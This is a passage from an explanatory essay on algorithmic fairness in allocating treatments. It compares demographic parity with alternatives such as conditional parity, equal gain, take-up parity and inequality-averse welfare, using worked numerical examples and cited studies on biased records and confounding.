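Parity can fully correct the biased rule's misallocation when places are scarce, because capacity then sets the treatment rate for both groups. With places for 25% of people, the biased rule treats 12.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0. Parity treats 25% of each group, which is the best possible use of the places, even though the recorded gain falls by 0.0156.

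All this depends on the groups being truly alike. If members of group 1 really did benefit by 0.5 less, the records would look exactly the same, and the loss of 0.0156 would be real. In between, suppose the records understate benefits in group 1 by some amount b and are right about group 0. Then

true cost = recorded cost − b × (share of the population that parity newly treats in group 1).

Parity newly treats 12.5% of group 1 here, or 6.25% of everyone, so it breaks even when the error b is 0.25. An analyst can calculate this break-even error for any study and judge whether an error that large is believable.

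### A physician who scores one group unfairly

Cui and colleagues use the example of a biased physician to motivate parity, but parity can make things worse in that example. Applicants for free medical care have a characteristic X that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true benefit of care is 2(X − 3), so care helps only people whose X is above 3, about 13 in 10,000.

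In their formula, the physician scores treated minority patients one point too low and untreated ones one point too high. This lowers the recorded benefit by 2 and moves the minority's cutoff from 3 to 4. (A physician who took a point off every minority patient, treated or not, would do no damage here, because the error would cancel out of the difference.)

If the minority's share of the population is p, parity gives everyone the cutoff 3 + p. The right cutoff is 3. The table gives the true gain per 10,000 people:

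| Minority share | Biased rule | Parity rule | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.21 | 3.50 | 7.64 |
| 20% | 6.27 | 6.45 | 7.64 |

With a minority share of 50%, parity lowers the true gain by 17%. It raises the majority's cutoff from 3 to 3.5, so about 11 in every 10,000 majority members lose care that would help them. It lowers the minority's cutoff from 4 to 3.5, but only 2 in every 10,000 minority members gain care, because so few people have an X that high. With a minority share of 20%, parity raises the true gain by 3%. The two rules produce the same true gain at a minority share of about 26%.

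Cui and colleagues point out that a rule learned from the biased scores differs from the rule that would be best without bias. A rule fitted to the same scores under exact parity also differs from that best rule. A planner who trusts the majority's scores and believes the groups are alike should apply the majority's unconstrained treatment rate to both groups. This satisfies parity and restores the cutoff of 3 for everyone.

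### Mislabelled job applicants

Parity does better when few people are near the cutoff. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider résumé scores from a biased hiring manager. Randomized field experiments have found this kind of bias in practice. In a version of their model with round numbers, the same share of each group looks qualified on paper. Of those who look qualified, 90% would be good hires, compared with 10% of the rest. Group B makes up a third of applicants, and the manager labels half of its good candidates as bad.

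Only 45% of the qualified-looking applicants in group B now have a good label, so a rule that maximizes accuracy on these labels rejects the whole group. Under parity, rejecting all of group B would mean rejecting all of group A too, which would be a much bigger mistake by the same labels. The best parity rule therefore accepts the qualified-looking applicants in both groups, which is the right decision. It would do so even if the manager labelled nearly all of group B's good candidates as bad.

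Blum and Stangl nevertheless call demographic parity inadequate. In their counterexample, half of group B's good candidates never enter the data, so the right rule selects a smaller share of group B in the data than in reality and violates parity there. A planner who equalizes selection rates on a complete list of applicants avoids this problem. Their objection looks mistaken when the only problem is wrong labels, because a wrong label doesn't change the share of a group that a given rule selects. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later derived exact conditions under which parity recovers the right rule. Both papers assume that the two groups are equally qualified.

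The direct repair is to correct the outcomes. Blum and Stangl give more weight to group B's positive records until positives make up the same share in both groups. This works for missing records and for mislabelled ones, but it can fail when the data have both problems. It also assumes the groups are equally qualified. A planner who doubts that could have new raters score a sample without knowing anyone's group.

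### Confounding can create a false cost

Recorded outcomes can be accurate and still give the wrong δ. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual cause, a confounder, which influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare.

Suppose half of group 1 has an illness that the records omit. Without treatment, the outcome is 6 for ill members and 10 for the others, and treatment adds 1.5 for everyone. Doctors treated 75% of the ill members and 25% of the others. Treated members average 8.5 and untreated members 9, so the treatment seems to do harm (δ = −0.5). In group 0, which is the same size, doctors treated people at random, so the δ estimated from the records is correct, at 1.5.

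The unconstrained rule treats all of group 0 and none of group 1. The parity rule treats everyone, because the two groups' recorded benefits average 0.5. Under parity, the recorded gain falls from 0.75 to 0.5, but the true gain doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, so the recorded loss does not reflect any real loss in welfare.

Parity corrects the mistake here only because group 0's records happen to be sound. If confounding made a harmful drug look good in group 0, parity could extend the drug to group 1. The reliable fix is to run a randomized trial or, if that isn't possible, to record the illness that the data omit. For the Oregon data, an analyst could avoid the problem by estimating the effect of winning the lottery instead of the effect of receiving Medicaid.

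### Small groups and noisy records

Estimates of benefit for a small group may be too high or too low on average by chance. If the groups are truly alike, parity removes most of the loss from this error, because the larger group's more reliable estimates mostly determine the common treatment rate. With a minority of 5%, it removes about 95% of that loss. But parity doesn't correct errors in ranking people within the group, and if the groups truly differ, it adds a real loss.

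More data from the small group reduces both kinds of error. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites cases where researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in their existing data. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) recommends that before anyone acts on a gap between small groups, they test whether it is larger than chance would produce.

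Mislabelled outcomes may be a more serious problem than missing records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares the two by removing members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or by changing some of their positive labels to negative. The wrong labels increased unfairness considerably more than the removals did. A planner with a limited budget for better data might therefore do more good by checking recorded outcomes than by adding records.

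### When the low benefit is real but could change

Sometimes δ is accurate and the treatment works less well for one group. Cui and colleagues list this as a source of unfairness, citing research that links discrimination to adverse birth outcomes. A course taught only in English will also do less for people who speak little English.

Parity doesn't directly help here. It sends more people to a treatment that does them little good, and the recorded loss is a real loss in welfare. Suppose that in the first example poor teaching lowered every benefit in group 1 by 0.5. Parity would lower the average gain by 0.0156, while fixing the teaching would raise it by 0.094, six times as much. Enrolling more of group 1 might lead to better teaching if schools improve courses for the students they have, but the parity rule doesn't ensure that they will.

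Earnings are a common outcome for job training, but whether they measure its benefit correctly depends on the training's purpose. Suppose a $900 course makes each trainee worth $1,000 more to employers, but employers pay 20% less to members of group 1 for the same work. Earnings in group 1 then rise by only $800, so a rule that requires the gain in earnings to exceed the cost excludes them. If the course is meant to raise skills, earnings understate its benefit to group 1. If it is meant to raise household income, $800 is the correct measure, and the unequal pay has to be corrected in the labour market.

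### Which way the bias runs

Bias in the records is not always a reason to impose parity. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) warns that fairness constraints can harm the groups they are supposed to protect. One of its examples is a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. The data are synthetic but closely mirror real hospital records. They cover about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients, and the programme has places for 2% of them.

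A rule that enrols the patients most likely to have high medical costs selects 205 Black patients. Demographic parity cuts that number to 113, because Black patients in these data are more likely to have high costs and so were enrolled at a higher rate under the original rule. The number of high-cost patients enrolled falls only from 758 to 747, a recorded loss of 1.5%.

Costs are also a biased measure of need. At the same predicted cost, Black patients are considerably more likely than white patients to have five or more chronic conditions, probably because they have had worse access to care. So the records understate the needs of Black patients, who lose 92 places under parity, and the real loss is probably larger than 1.5%. Such bias makes the real loss smaller than the recorded loss only when parity moves treatment towards the group whose benefit the records understate. This happens among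 women aged 25 to 34, where Black patients have lower costs than white patients and parity enrols more of them.

The direct fix is to predict health instead of costs, as the researchers who discovered the problem suggested. Corbett-Davies and colleagues go further and estimate how much the programme would improve each patient's health. The estimated benefit was almost unrelated to the patient's number of chronic conditions (a correlation of 0.05), so the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones the programme helps most.

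The same questions apply to the losses measured earlier. In the Oregon study, someone who stays away from doctors for lack of an interpreter runs up no medical debt, so free care may seem to save that person nothing. If this is common among people who don't use English, and parity gives them more care, the $9 cost of parity could be an overestimate. In the COMPAS study, the outcome is rearrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that police are much more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people than white people for the same drug crimes, so some of the 70 extra rearrests per 1,000 defendants may reflect policing instead of crime. They suggest using arrests for violent crime, which seem less affected by this bias.

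### The dispute over parity

Critics of parity argue that it ignores need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with diabetes screening, using survey data on about 15,000 US adults. Screening is worthwhile for people whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Parity would screen 75% of each group by raising the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. Some higher-risk Asian Americans would then miss a test they need, and some lower-risk white Americans would take one they are better off without. Because there are enough tests for everyone, this is levelling down, which leaves some people in both groups worse off and no one better off.

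They also prove that when places are unlimited, the best rule violates parity for almost every possible pair of risk distributions. Requiring exact parity therefore nearly always means using a worse rule, but it could be only slightly worse.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines causal fairness criteria, such as the requirement that a person's race have no effect on a college's decision, even through its effect on schooling and test scores. It proves that such criteria almost always lead to a rule that everyone who values both graduation and diversity would reject, because another rule does better on both. Critics of parity sometimes cite this result, but it doesn't cover demographic parity. Parity can help the group with the lower treatment rate, as the example with places for a quarter of the population showed.

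Defenders of parity reply that relying on recorded benefits carries past injustice into new decisions. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, imagine a fair world in which attributes such as race have no effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly. When they adjust data to approximate that world, fairness constraints no longer reduce predictive performance, both in simulations and in US mortgage data. The result depends on the premise that the groups would not differ without discrimination or biased data.

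Even if that premise is true, it justifies less for treatments than for predictions. Suppose a drug works less well for one group because decades of pollution have damaged its members' lungs. In a fair world the drug would have helped them as much as anyone, but it has to work on the lungs they have now. The injustice is a good reason to compensate them or develop a better drug, but not to give them one that harms them. The case is different when a physician scores patients unfairly, because those patients would benefit from treatment today. Defenders who appeal to past injustice need to show which situation applies.

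Loftus and colleagues discuss a case where the injustice arose before the admissions decisions. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more women applied to the most selective departments. The original researchers attributed those choices partly to how society and schools had steered women. An admissions office could equalize the overall rates, but this would not change how society and schools steer women's choices.

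Group parity can also miss the people whom an injustice has hurt most. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) models university applicants from rich and poor regions and argues that remedies based on race alone can conflict with progress against regional inequality. A parity rule selects the members of each group with the highest recorded benefit. If applicants from rich regions are better prepared, and preparation raises recorded benefit, the extra places for a disadvantaged group go first to its members from those regions.

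The other defence, that equal access has value of its own, doesn't depend on the records being biased. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that a fair procedure might also build trust and so improve later results, but they say supporters of formal criteria rarely spell out the ethical case. The argument is more persuasive for a free place at college, which most applicants want, than for a blood test. White Americans with a 1% risk of diabetes gain nothing from equal screening rates if they would rather skip the test once they know that risk.

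## Would another fairness requirement cost less?

In the running example, some requirements reduce the gain less than demographic parity does, and one reduces it four times as much. The table shows each reduction from the best unconstrained gain, which is 0.625 with places for everyone and 0.5 with places for a quarter of the population.

| Requirement | Cost, places for everyone | Cost, places for 25% |
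|---|---|---|
| Same share of each group treated (demographic parity) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Same share treated among people alike in a chosen feature | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature |
| Same average gain in each group | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Same share treated among people with δ above zero | 0 | 0.031 |
| Average gain of at least 0.1 in each group | 0 | 0.038 |
| Smallest treatment gap on the Pareto frontier | 0 | 0.125 |

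The requirements with zero cost are ones the best unconstrained rule already meets, so imposing them changes nobody's treatment and leaves the gap at 50 percentage points.

### Parity among people who are alike in a relevant way

Conditional demographic parity requires equal treatment rates across groups only among people who share a feature that policymakers accept as a reason for different treatment. Cui and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves the same share of each group within every credit grade. Overall approval rates can still differ if one group has better grades.

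The feature divides the population into strata, and each stratum is a separate parity problem with its own multiplier and pair of thresholds. An analyst can find these values with one bisection per stratum, using group 1's share of that stratum as p. A cap on places links the strata, because the multiplier on the cap must be the same in all of them.

For the version with a tolerance, the formula that Cui and colleagues print limits each stratum's gap multiplied by its share of the population. If implemented as printed, it would permit a gap of 30 points in a stratum with a third of the population when the tolerance is 10. The gaps in their simulations stay close to the stated tolerances, so their code probably doesn't have this problem.

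Conditional parity costs less than overall parity when the feature accounts for the difference between the groups. Suppose applicants in the running example fall into three bands of schooling, and δ is above 1 in the top band, between −1 and 1 in the middle band, and below −1 in the bottom band. The top band contains only members of group 1 and the bottom band only members of group 0, so neither has two groups to compare. In the middle band, the unconstrained rule already treats half of each group, so conditional parity costs nothing.

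Conditional parity can also cost more than demographic parity. Suppose half of each group lives in each of two towns. The first town has the benefits of the running example, and the second has the same benefits with the groups swapped. The unconstrained rule treats 50% of each group overall, so demographic parity costs nothing. But within each town the groups' treatment rates differ by 50 points, and closing both gaps costs 0.125. Whenever the feature being conditioned on (here, the town) has the same distribution in both groups, conditional parity implies demographic parity, so it can't cost less.

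So the choice of feature largely determines the result before anyone estimates a benefit. If the feature nearly determines δ, the requirement has no real effect. A feature shaped by past discrimination, such as a score from the biased physician discussed earlier, builds that discrimination into the definition of who is alike. Berkeley's 1973 admissions roughly met conditional parity by department, but whether that is reassuring depends on why women applied to the departments they did. Conditional parity is the better choice when the planner can defend the feature to the people it excludes.

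Dividing people into strata also leaves less data in each one. In Oregon, conditional parity reduced the gain by about half a percent, but the gap within income bands on held-out data still averaged 6.6 points when the target was zero, compared with 1.7 points for overall parity.

### Equal average gain

A planner may care more about how much each group gains than about who gets treated. Cui and colleagues discuss an extension of their method to what they call value fairness, which requires the expected gain, E[δ · d], to be the same in both groups.

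With unlimited places, no rule can raise either group above its unconstrained gain, so equalizing the gains requires lowering the higher one. In the running example, group 1's gain must fall from 1.125 to 0.125 while group 0's stays at 0.125, which costs 0.5 overall. In general, the cost is the better-off group's share of the population multiplied by the difference in gains. Halving the difference therefore costs half as much as closing it, whereas halving the treatment gap costs a quarter as much as closing that gap.

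Cui and colleagues offer a closed-form rule for this problem, which treats a person when

δ × (1 − λψ(S)) > 0.

It fails in the running example. The bracket is the same for everyone in a group, so changing λ can't move a group's threshold away from zero. The policy treats everyone in the group who would benefit if the bracket is positive, everyone who would be harmed if it is negative, and nobody if it is zero. Group 1's gain can therefore only be 1.125, −0.125 or 0. As λ rises from zero, group 0's gain stays at 0.125, which equals none of these. Negative values of λ don't make the gains equal either.

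The Lagrangian is correct, but at λ = 1/2 the bracket is zero for all of group 1, so every decision about its members is a tie. The planner has to break the ties in a way that produces a gain of 0.125. The planner could use a lottery to treat one in nine of the people who would benefit, treat only the 4% with the most to gain, or treat everyone with a benefit between 0 and 1 and turn away everyone with a larger one. All three rules are equally good by this criterion.

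Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, find a similar oddity for classifiers that must satisfy parity of predictive value. For a lender, this means that the same share of approved borrowers in each group repays. Sometimes the most profitable way to achieve it is to select the least promising members of one group. Demographic parity avoids this problem when the rule may use the group label, because the best rule then always selects the people with the most to gain in each group.

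Equal gain is also a poor remedy for biased records, because it relies on the recorded outcomes in both the objective and the constraint. In the earlier example, two groups truly benefit alike, but the records understate every benefit in group 1 by 0.5. The highest recorded gain in group 1 is 0.0625, so the planner has to cut group 0's gain to that level. The true gain then falls from 0.219 to 0.125, whereas demographic parity would have raised it to 0.234.

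The criterion makes more sense when places are scarce and the treatment helps everyone. Suppose each treated member of group 1 gains 2, each treated member of group 0 gains 1, the groups are the same size, and there are places for 30% of people. Treating 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 fills every place and gives both groups an average gain of 0.4. Demographic parity would treat 30% of each group, for average gains of 0.6 and 0.3. A planner whose goal is equal results could reasonably accept the lower total gain.

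*Fair Policy Targeting* uses the Next 36 data to study a one-sided version of the requirement, in which women's average gain must be at least as large as men's. It compares the best rule that ignores gender with one that must also meet this requirement. Adding the requirement raised women's start-up rate from 28.8% to 33.1% and lowered men's from 28.5% to 26.5%, and the overall rate fell by about 0.3 points. With the requirement, both groups did worse than under the best rule that could use gender. The sample is too small to be sure of any of these differences.

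### Equal rates among people who would benefit

Many people who object to demographic parity would accept a narrower version, which requires the rule to treat, in each group, the same share of the people who would benefit. But nobody can identify those people, even after treatment.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, prove that data generally can't determine these shares. Suppose a rule gives job training to half of a group. In that half, 70% would find work with training and 40% without it. In the other half, the figures are 50% and 40%. If training never keeps anyone from finding work, it helps 30% of the first half and 10% of the second, so the rule reaches 75% of the people it could help. But the averages could be the same if training helped some people find work and kept others from finding it. By their formula, the rule could then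 be reaching anywhere from 38% to 86% of the people it could help, and even a perfect randomized trial couldn't narrow that range, however large the trial was.

The range becomes a single number if the treatment never harms anyone. The share reached is then the rule's gain in the group divided by the gain from treating the whole group. Kallus and Zhou consider this assumption reasonable for many programmes that hand out a benefit, but no data can confirm it. They also show how the bounds widen as the assumed amount of harm grows. They intend these tools mainly for assessing disparities, not for setting group thresholds.

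A planner can impose a similar requirement based on expected benefit instead, by treating equal shares of the people in each group whose δ is above zero. With unlimited places, this always loses no benefit. With places for 25% of people in the running example, it means treating half of those expected to benefit in each group, which is 37.5% of group 1 and 12.5% of group 0. The loss is 0.031, a quarter of the loss under parity. This requirement suits a scarce treatment that a larger share of one group really does need, such as diabetes screening when there are too few tests. But it offers little protection against biased records, because anyone whose recorded benefit is wrongly negative is left out of the comparison.

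### Equal take-up

When a planner can offer a treatment but cannot require it, equal offers may lead to very unequal take-up. Zhou therefore argues that fairness should apply to take-up.

The choice greatly affects the cost. Suppose that in the running example everyone in group 1 accepts an offer, but only half of group 0 does, regardless of how much they would benefit. Nobody gets the treatment without an offer.

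| | Offers (group 1, group 0) | Take-up (group 1, group 0) | Overall gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75%, 25% | 75%, 12.5% | 0.594 | – |
| Equal offers | 58%, 58% | 58%, 29% | 0.510 | 0.083 |
| Equal take-up | 33%, 67% | 33%, 33% | 0.333 | 0.260 |

Requiring equal take-up reduces the benefit from treatment about three times as much as requiring equal offers. To make up for the people who decline, the planner has to offer the treatment to members of group 0 who would lose up to 1.67 by accepting it.

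Removing the obstacle would be better than either constraint, if it is affordable. If everyone in group 0 accepted offers, the unconstrained gain would rise to 0.625, and requiring equal take-up would reduce it by 0.125. Zhou recommends first finding out whether a disparity comes from lower benefit or from lower response to the offer, because the remedies differ. For the food-benefit reminders in San Francisco, Zhou suggests more intensive outreach, help with the process and easier interview arrangements. Take-up parity is a better criterion than parity of offers when low response reflects barriers that these measures address, but a worse one when people decline because they have correctly judged that the treatment isn't right for them.

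### The fairest rule that wastes nothing

*Fair Policy Targeting* rules out levelling down by construction, because it picks the fairest rule from the Pareto frontier alone.

In the running example, the method selects the unconstrained rule when places are unlimited and the parity rule when there are places for 25% of people. Between these capacities, it can close part of the treatment gap. With places for 37.5% of people, it treats 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. It treats no more of group 0 because everyone else in that group would be harmed. The gap falls from 50 points to 25 at a cost of 0.031. Full parity would cost 0.125 and give group 0 an average gain of 0.094, compared with 0.125 under the method.

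The search for the fairest rule sets the weight on each group's welfare, so the planner doesn't have to state it, which is advertised as an advantage. In the Next 36 data, the rule with the smallest gap corresponded to a weight of 0.92 on women's average outcome and 0.08 on men's. Because women made up 27% of applicants, one woman's success counted more than 30 times as much as one man's. A less extreme weight might have selected the same rule, since only a limited number of rules are on the frontier. A planner should look at these weights before adopting the rule.

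The method is preferable to parity for someone who trusts the outcome data and objects to making both groups worse off. It does not address distrust of the data, because the frontier comes from the same records.

### Minimum gains for groups

A floor guarantees each group a minimum average gain and doesn't otherwise change the assignment rule. In the running example with places for 25% of people, a floor of 0.1 gives group 0 four-fifths of the average gain it would get under parity, and reduces the overall benefit by less than a third as much as parity does.

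Treatment rates can't be equalized in some programmes. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, study where to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power plants. A scrubber cleans the air for everyone downwind, rich and poor, so neither group has its own treatment rate. Kim and colleagues link 459 plants to death rates among 2.2 million older Americans and look for the rule on the Pareto frontier with the smallest difference in benefit between high-poverty areas and the rest. That rule narrowed the difference but produced a smaller total benefit than rules chosen for efficiency.

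Kim and colleagues then added a floor for only the low-poverty areas, which benefit more from scrubbers. Those areas had to do at least as well as under the most efficient rule with a budget of 20% of the cost of equipping every plant. They report that meeting the floor took a budget of at least 30%, about $4.9 billion more, and left a larger difference between the areas than the fair rule without the floor. But the most efficient rule already meets the floor with a 20% budget, and it should be on the frontier. The extra money is therefore probably due to either a demand for a smaller difference or the approximations in their search. They also tried budgets mostly in steps of ten percentage points, so the budget needed could be lower than 30%.

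### Protecting people with poor outcomes

Demographic parity can hold while the worst-off people in both groups go untreated. Suppose half of each group has an outcome of 2 without treatment and would gain 1, while the other half has an outcome of 10 and would gain 2. Treatment is available for half the population. The rule with the best average outcome treats the second half of each group, which satisfies parity and gives an average of 7.

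The method in *Fairness-Oriented Learning for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2023) maximizes the average outcome while keeping results at the bottom of the distribution above a set threshold. In the example, the planner could require the poorest half to average at least 2.5. Meeting that requirement means moving half of the places to them, which lowers the overall average to 6.75. This constraint needs no group label. The optimization problem is non-convex, so a solver can get stuck on a rule that isn't the best. The planner also has to choose a threshold that some rule can reach.

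Inequality-averse welfare replaces the single threshold with weights that fall gradually from the poorest person to the richest. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) focus on such weights in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*. In the standard version, the poorest person has a weight of 2, the person in the middle 1 and the richest 0, and total welfare equals average income multiplied by one minus the Gini index of inequality. With these weights, the best choice in the example is to treat the poorer half, which gives an average outcome of 6.5.

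There is no simple threshold on δ for such a rule. A person's weight depends on their rank, and their rank depends on whom else the rule treats, so the planner can't decide person by person even at a fixed price. Kitagawa and Tetenov search over simple rules instead. They use 9,223 people from the job training study described in the first section, and rules with cutoffs for education and prior earnings:

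| Rule chosen to maximize | Share treated | Average earnings | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 95% | $16,646 | – |
| Standard Gini welfare | 80% | $16,462 | 14% |
| Welfare with more weight on the poorest | 52% | $16,153 | 37% |

The gain is measured from $15,311, the average with nobody treated. The Gini rule gives up $184 per person and raises welfare, by its own measure, by the equivalent of only $32. Most of the improvement went to people between the 40th and 80th percentiles of earnings, not to the poorest.

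Kitagawa and Tetenov got better results than with cutoff rules when they used a linear score, which let education and earnings trade off against each other. The linear rule that maximized average earnings reached $16,670. It also scored slightly higher on Gini welfare than the cutoff rule designed to maximize Gini welfare. They give no standard errors for any of these figures, so the small differences may be noise.

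These approaches are preferable to parity when the concern is poverty or low survival wherever it occurs, or when the rule must not use the group label. However, they don't guarantee anything to a particular group. Kitagawa and Tetenov's measure depends only on the overall distribution of income, so a rule could exclude an entire group without lowering its score if that distribution stayed the same.

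### Asking people what parity is worth

A planner who is unsure how far to pursue fairness can survey the public. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did this for rides to court under a fixed budget, and Zhou suggests using their approach to guide choices about take-up as well.

For demographic parity, the useful answer is how much average gain respondents would give up to narrow the treatment gap. Suppose they would give up at most 0.0025 to narrow it by one percentage point. That is 0.25 per unit of gap, so the planner can set ω to 0.25 instead of choosing a tolerance arbitrarily. In the running example, this leaves a gap of 25 points and lowers average gain by 0.031.

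Respondents who support equal treatment rates in the abstract may change their minds on learning that, with places for everyone, exact parity would wipe out group 0's entire gain. Planners should therefore show them how each option affects each group's outcomes as well as its treatment rate. Planners should also report the affected groups' answers separately, since an average over the whole public could mostly reflect people who will never need the treatment.
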